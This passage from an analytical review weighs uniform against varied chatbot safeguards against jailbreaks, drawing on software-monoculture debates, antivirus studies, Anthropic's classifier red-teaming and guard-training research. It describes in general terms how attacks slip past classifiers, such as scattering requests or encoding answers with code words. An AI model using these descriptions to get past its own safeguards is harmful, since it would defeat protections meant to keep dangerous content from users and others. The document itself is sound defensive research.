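The system can catch a jailbreak even if it works on the draft model only some of the time. With 20 drafts, the system refuses when at least four are unsafe. If each draft independently had a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, the system would catch the jailbreak 89 per cent of the time. If the chance were 1 per cent, as it might be for a harmless prompt, the system would refuse about once in 25,000 cases. But real drafts for the same prompt resemble one another, which is probably why Cai and colleagues found that writing more of them hardly changed the share of jailbreaks missed at most thresholds.

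They tested the safeguard with automated jailbreaks made for three large models. Two of their draft models, with 125 and 135 million parameters, were hundreds of times smaller than the largest of the three. With the better of these two draft models, the safeguard reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4 per cent compared with the same guard model reading only the prompt, and by 17.4 per cent compared with the guard model reading the large model's finished answer. All three arrangements handled about 98 per cent of harmless prompts correctly. The new safeguard took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to catch a jailbreak, whereas waiting for the large model to finish could take more than five minutes.

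The results varied widely around the averages. The reduction compared with reading only the prompt was 57 per cent for one method of generating jailbreaks and about 8 per cent for the other. Jailbreaks from the first method had transferred to some small models up to 88 per cent of the time, while most transfer rates for the second were below 20 per cent. In the comparison with reading finished answers, the standard deviation was 44.7 percentage points around an average of 17.4, so the safeguard probably did worse in some settings.

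A good draft model is therefore easy for attackers to fool. Two newer small models resisted most of the jailbreaks, so they would make poor detectors.

Cai and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the draft model but did not test any. Such an attacker needs a prompt that jailbreaks the large model while the small one still writes harmless drafts. They argue that this is difficult because the two models divide text into different units, which hampers an automated search that changes a prompt unit by unit. The argument doesn't apply when a person or another language model rewords the request. A jailbreak too difficult for the small model to follow might also produce only harmless drafts.

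A jailbreak that transfers widely gets past varied deployments but should trigger the draft model's warning. A specialised one may escape the warning but will work on few deployments. An operator could therefore combine the draft model with varied deployments, although none of these studies tested the two together.

### Which differences reduce transfer

The evidence that differences between models reduce transfer is strongest for using a different base model. Tan and colleagues found that attacks transferred less between models with unrelated bases in most combinations, though often not much less. Differences in how models convert images into internal representations can almost entirely stop image jailbreaks from transferring, but they don't help against text jailbreaks.

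Fine-tuning models on different data did not remove the weaknesses they inherited from a common base. None of these studies varied only the base model's training data. Angell and colleagues showed that making models more similar increases transfer, so keeping their training data separate might reduce it, but that is still an assumption.

Only a few examples support using different types of safeguard, such as the guard model that caught image attacks that text-only models missed. Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers outside the chatbot, partly because developers can update them separately, but they did not measure whether jailbreaks transfer between these classifiers. An operator who gives each deployment a different type of safeguard is mostly assuming that jailbreaks will not transfer.

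## Deployed systems and their updates

Computer security experts have argued since 2003 about whether it is safe for most of the world to run the same software. Ordinary software has a much longer record of attacks than chatbots do. Some experts in that debate objected that a uniform system may be easier to maintain, a possible benefit that transfer measurements leave out.

### One operating system for almost everyone

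In 2002, Microsoft Windows made up 94 per cent of American sales in its part of the consumer software market. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that this left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks at the same time. Spare computers protect an organisation against random faults, but an attack that works on one copy of Windows also works on the spares. Geer and colleagues recommended using more than one operating system, which they compared to farmers growing more than one crop.

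Critics of software monoculture were mainly worried about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) presents both sides of the argument. Geer explains that a worm turns each victim into a new attacker and spreads most easily when all the computers are alike. If $n$ operating systems were equally common and a worm could infect only one of them, it would find a suitable target $1/n$ as often, like the virus in van Houte and colleagues' bacterial mixtures. This part of the argument does not carry over to jailbreaks, because a jailbroken chatbot doesn't attack other chatbots and people who share jailbreaks can choose where to try them.

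Geer also argues that monocultures need ever more pesticide and surveillance, so a farmer must "like the Red Queen, run faster and faster" to stay in place. In computing, the extra effort comes from the staff who maintain the machines. This use of the Red Queen is closer to Van Valen's than to Bell's, since it concerns the growing effort needed to defend a uniform population rather than the advantage of rare types.

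Aucsmith replies that diversity has costs too. Airlines standardise their aircraft because that makes them cheaper to buy and maintain, even though one design defect could then ground the whole fleet. *Security Guru* (Associated Press, 2004) reported two further objections. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, said that adding Linux would only create a "duoculture", which would hardly deter skilled attackers, while thousands of operating systems would be impossible to connect. The security consultant Marcus Ranum compared diversity to planting three strains of corn, which protects against some diseases but won't stop deer from eating all three if there is no fence.

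Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 warning, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) notes that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differed in their firewalls, antivirus software and updates. He also argues that one system secured by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff, and that having two lets an attacker choose the weaker one. He still considers monoculture dangerous, but thinks maintaining existing infrastructure matters more.

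Chatbots probably have less of the accidental variety that limited the Storm worm. A hundred bookshops that connect to the publisher's chatbot over the Internet all use the same model and safeguards, even if their computers differ.

### Which attacks uniformity helps against

The US Air Force faced this choice when it decided to put almost identical software on its desktop computers. It asked for a workshop on the risks, which Birman and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, summarised. They separate attacks by what the attacker exploits:

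- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a computer. Uniformity helps, because experts can check one set-up thoroughly and copy it everywhere.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because every computer has the same flaws.
- Trust attacks exploit one machine's trust in another. Variety can make these worse, because it raises the chance that some machine is easy to break into.

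Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead, partly because they believed configuration attacks were the most common. They expected attackers to turn to technology attacks next, and recommended automatic variation as a defence. Each computer runs the same program but arranges it differently in memory, so an attack that relies on a particular arrangement fails. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system. The defence may fail, and it often turns a takeover into a crash.

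Automatic variation avoids most of the cost that Aucsmith and Schneier object to, because nobody has to write or maintain a second program. Chatbot safeguards have no established equivalent. The closest technique is Tan and colleagues' secret rearrangement of a model's weights before fine-tuning. Most jailbreaks depend on how the model interprets a request, so they would still work after a change that keeps every answer the same.

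Geer returned to the subject in *The Evolution of Security* (2007). He writes that automation might be able to manage all computers if they are alike, but that no pathogen can reach every one if they are all different. He cites simulations in which the risk of a general collapse jumped once about 40 per cent of computers were alike. He also describes an experiment with honeybees, whose queens mate with about 12 males on average. Colonies with several fathers became infected as often as colonies with one, but more of their workers survived and the outcome varied less. For an operator, variety might similarly limit how much access each break-in gives, even if it does not prevent break-ins.

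### Do antivirus products miss different malware?

Many companies separately build antivirus products for the same task, so researchers can check whether these safeguards miss the same malware. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, took malicious programs that decoy computers had collected in 2008 and had antivirus products scan each one daily for up to 30 days. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the study with malware from August 2012. Both groups left out products that missed more than a tenth of the scans. Including those products would have made combinations look better than they are.

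| | 2008 malware | 2012 malware |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 1,599 | 922 |
| Products tested | 32 | 42 |
| Products kept for the comparison | 26 | 35 |
| Single products that caught everything | None | None |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | Under 12% |
| Trios that caught everything | 52% | Under 24% |

A pair of products catches a program if either one raises an alarm, so this is evidence about layering. The products missed different programs, but in 2012 the best three each missed only about one scan in 20,000. A buyer who knew which three they were would have gained little from a second product. Buyers can't be sure in advance which products will be best, which is a modest argument for using two. Some malware was hard for nearly every product to detect, and one program got past 31 of them.

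The results probably overstate the benefit of layering, for two reasons. The decoys collected whatever malware was spreading, so none of it had been written to evade a particular pair of products. Someone who knew which two products a company used could test a file against both before sending it. The researchers also had only malicious files, so they could not count false alarms, and a product that flagged every file would have scored perfectly.

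Using several products also shortened the time during which a new program could get through, because a company is exposed only until the fastest of their makers learns to recognise the program. The scanning service both groups used passes every sample to all the makers, so a discovery by one can improve the others' products.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed tests of safeguards built for real use. The tests cover only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the chatbot's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*,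 the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but increased computation by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that both classifiers were vulnerable because neither could compare the request with the answer. Some attacks scattered a request among harmless material. Others disguised the answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. For example, if a chatbot uses a code word for the culprit in a detective novel, a classifier that reads only the answer cannot detect that the answer names the culprit. The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that could compare the request with the answer.

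Paid testers attacked each design. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Cost relative to the exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | About 67% |
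| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 100% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | About 19% |
| Final system, with internal probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | About 2.5% |

The exchange classifier cut the rate by more than half but used 50 per cent more computation than the separate pair. With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could be luck. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, the new one would have two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer designs, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, makes the comparison firmer, as chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to classify answers than the old design did, so some of the improvement may come from model size rather than from processing both sides of the exchange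 together.

This result is evidence against assuming that two components protect better than one. The same attacks might also have passed a third classifier that read only requests and a fourth that read only answers. Cunningham and colleagues say that adding a separate answer classifier to the exchange classifier could increase protection, but they did not test this combination, so the result doesn't show that one classifier is better than a well-chosen pair.

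### A sequence that saves money

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a small exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The small one reads everything and sends about 10 per cent of traffic to the large one, which decides whether to block it. An attack only has to get past one of the two, not both as in a layered defence, because the large one never sees what the small one lets through.

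Suppose the small classifier misses 1 per cent of attacks and the large one 10 per cent, independently. A sequence blocks an attack only if both catch it, so it misses 10.9 per cent, whereas two true layers, either of which could block the attack, would miss only 0.1 per cent. If the large classifier also missed everything the small one missed, the sequence would miss 10 per cent. Differences in what the two classifiers miss therefore slightly weaken a sequence, although they strengthen layers. Cunningham and colleagues could not let the small classifier block requests on its own, because it would have blocked about a tenth of all conversations.

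The final system adds a probe, which requires almost no extra computation because it reads internal activity that the chatbot has already computed. The probe screens all traffic, and a combination of a probe and an external classifier judges whatever it flags. On stored examples of jailbreaks, the two seemed to detect different signs of an attack, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The combination is a good example of useful variety within one service. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes blocked almost none of their prompts, so the benefit depends on how developers train a probe, not just on adding a different kind of safeguard.

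Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, well below the first version's rate of false refusals. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, meaning here an attack that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. Because the testers adapted to the defence, this result is more convincing than a high score on a fixed list of attacks. But even if the final system were no safer than the earlier two-classifier sequence, this much testing would find at most one high-risk vulnerability about half the time. The tests therefore show that the probes let the system provide protection with much less computation, but they don't establish that the protection became stronger.

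The attacks that evaded the old design's classifiers also made the chatbot less useful to the attacker, just as overcoming a host's resistance can make a parasite spread less well. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. But this drawback need not make the jailbreaks disappear, since an attacker can save them and use easier ones wherever those work.

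These components all protect the same service, so the results concern how to build a defence rather than whether each deployment should have a different one.

### Repairing every copy at once

A new resistance gene spreads through a host population only as its carriers reproduce, whereas a developer can repair a safeguard once and copy the repair to every deployment the same day. If repairs are fast enough, jailbreaks may do less damage to a uniform service than to a varied one, even though each jailbreak works on more of the uniform service.

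We can measure the damage in shop-days, the number of open bookshops multiplied by the number of days they stay open. Suppose a uniform service takes $D_u$ days to repair and a service with $K$ equally common variants takes $D_v$. With transfer probability $t$, the uniform service does better on average if

$$D_u < D_v\left[\frac{1}{K} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)t\right].$$

If ten variants take ten days to repair, the uniform service must be ready within one day when nothing transfers, within 5.5 days at $t = 0.5$, and within about nine days at $t = 0.9$. So when jailbreaks transfer easily, a small advantage in speed is enough to make up for a lack of variety. This calculation is an inference, and it ignores how often each service is broken. The uniform service might well be faster to repair, because its developers have only one safeguard to understand, test and correct. A varied service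 can also copy repairs quickly among shops with the same variant, so an operator doesn't have to give up either variety or speed completely.

Fast repairs help little when a single leaked answer causes all the harm, because nobody can take the answer back. They also depend on somebody noticing the jailbreak, and they do not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

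When every system receives the same update, any mistake in it reaches them all. Some of the antivirus products that Cukier and colleagues tested stopped detecting malware they had previously caught. The worst product stopped detecting 139 of the 922 malware programs, possibly because its makers had removed or merged detection rules. Bookshops that all receive such an update lose the same protection on the same day, whereas a company with several products has another chance to catch the file. Trying an update on a few shops first would give some of the same protection, but the others would wait longer for the repair.

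### Newer models can be easier to jailbreak

Replacing a model with its successor is a larger update, and it can also make jailbreaks more successful. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with an automated search for varied jailbreaks. It reported that attacks asking for misinformation succeeded 29 per cent of the time on Gemma 2, 99 per cent on Gemma 3 and 77 per cent on Gemma 4. A language model judged the answers, and a check with a second judge suggested that a separate result for copyright requests depended on the choice of judge.

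The revised version, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), explains that the original figures of 29, 99 and 77 per cent counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Many of those answers may have been harmless. The revised study still found Gemma 3 the most vulnerable generation, but it ran each test only three times, and the models differed in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters. It supports the claim that a newer model is not automatically safer, but gives little evidence of how much less safe Gemma 3 was.

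The correction matters even more when attacks are transferred between generations. When the researchers replayed attacks on generations other than the one they were developed against, Gemma 3 failed to refuse 44 to 46 per cent of the time, but only 4.5 to 6.7 per cent of the attacks produced harmful answers. Across all pairs of different generations, attacks produced harmful answers 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.3 to 33.7 per cent on the generation they were developed against. The attacks were therefore mostly specific to one generation, which is closer to the matching-alleles model than Dziemian and colleagues' finding that attacks on the most resistant model often worked on weaker ones.

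This supports updating, because a new model would make most stored jailbreaks useless. It is also some of the better evidence for variety, since even models from the same family shared few harmful jailbreaks. Part of the gap may be due to chance, though, because some of the attacks would fail if repeated on the same model. Attackers can also run a new search on each new generation, as the researchers did.

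### Guards that train on new attacks

A developer can retrain a guard model without changing the chatbot. The guard in *AdaptiveGuard* has 137 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the Llama Guard model it outperformed, and each update adjusts only a small part of its weights. The guard needed up to 38 updates to learn an attack type, and it was not tested against attackers who responded to the updates.

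Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard against an automated attacker that also kept improving. In each of 20 rounds, the attacker looked for prompts the current guard would misclassify, and the guard then trained on them. The attacker disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the guard would not learn to block anything with an unusual form. The finished guard recognised an average of 95.0 per cent of harmful prompts across nine standard tests, compared with 89.0 per cent for the best existing guard. The finished guard passed nearly all ordinary harmless prompts but wrongly blocked 20 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A guard trained on a fixed collection of prompts from the final attacker recognised 89.6 per cent of harmful prompts, so continued adaptation seems to have helped.

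Qi and colleagues also saved versions of the attacker and the guard at several stages of training and tested them against each other. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, and later attackers beat earlier guards more often. In Brockhurst and colleagues' terms, this looks like escalation, where rarity brings no advantage. In a fluctuating contest, a later guard would have become weaker against some older attacks. But the training method favours escalation, because the attacker keeps its successful strategies and each guard starts from the previous one.

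The guard did face an adaptive attacker in those tests, with up to 60 tries per request, but it was the same attacking system that had trained the guard. Qi and colleagues also tested the guard on kinds of attack that they had kept out of training. The share of these attacks that got past the guard fell from 54 per cent at an early stage to 26 per cent at the last, but nobody adjusted the prompts when they failed. Neither test shows how the guard would do against an unfamiliar attacker who adapts to it.

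There is reason to expect it would do worse. Two earlier projects had also trained defenders against improving attackers, and Qi and colleagues' own attacker succeeded on 92 to 100 per cent of requests against the four defenders those projects had released. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* (2026) found a similar weakness in models retrained against one family of attacks. Three rounds of retraining reduced that family's success rate to safe levels, but other families still succeeded at least 10 per cent of the time. Training on several families did not fully solve the problem either, because no mix of harmful and harmless examples gave acceptable results for direct requests, false refusals and unfamiliar attacks at once.

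These results support training on a variety of attacks and, less clearly, using a variety of guards. If every guard has gaps where its training included few examples of an attack, guards trained on different attacks might have different gaps, but none of these studies tested such guards together.

### Why real incidents don't settle the question

How often attackers break common and rare systems in practice may not show which have stronger safeguards. A popular chatbot may suffer more jailbreaks than an obscure one with weaker safeguards, simply because more people try to jailbreak it. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) explains that common software suffers more malware because attackers prefer popular targets and because infections spread faster when more computers are vulnerable. Only the first reason clearly applies to chatbots.

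An obscure chatbot benefits from being ignored, but this is not evidence that its safeguards are strong, because attackers may just be spending their time elsewhere. A publisher who gave each bookshop a different safeguard would gain little from this effect, because attackers interested in the novels would still target the whole chain of shops.

Many successful attacks also go unreported. A person who finds a useful jailbreak has a reason to keep it quiet, and the company may never notice. Even paid testing misses some jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

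No company appears to have published a comparison of uniform and varied deployments under attack. An operator could run such a comparison by giving half of its shops the same safeguard and randomly assigning one of several safeguards to each of the rest. Attackers must not be able to tell the two groups apart, and even then they could try a jailbreak that worked in one group on the other.
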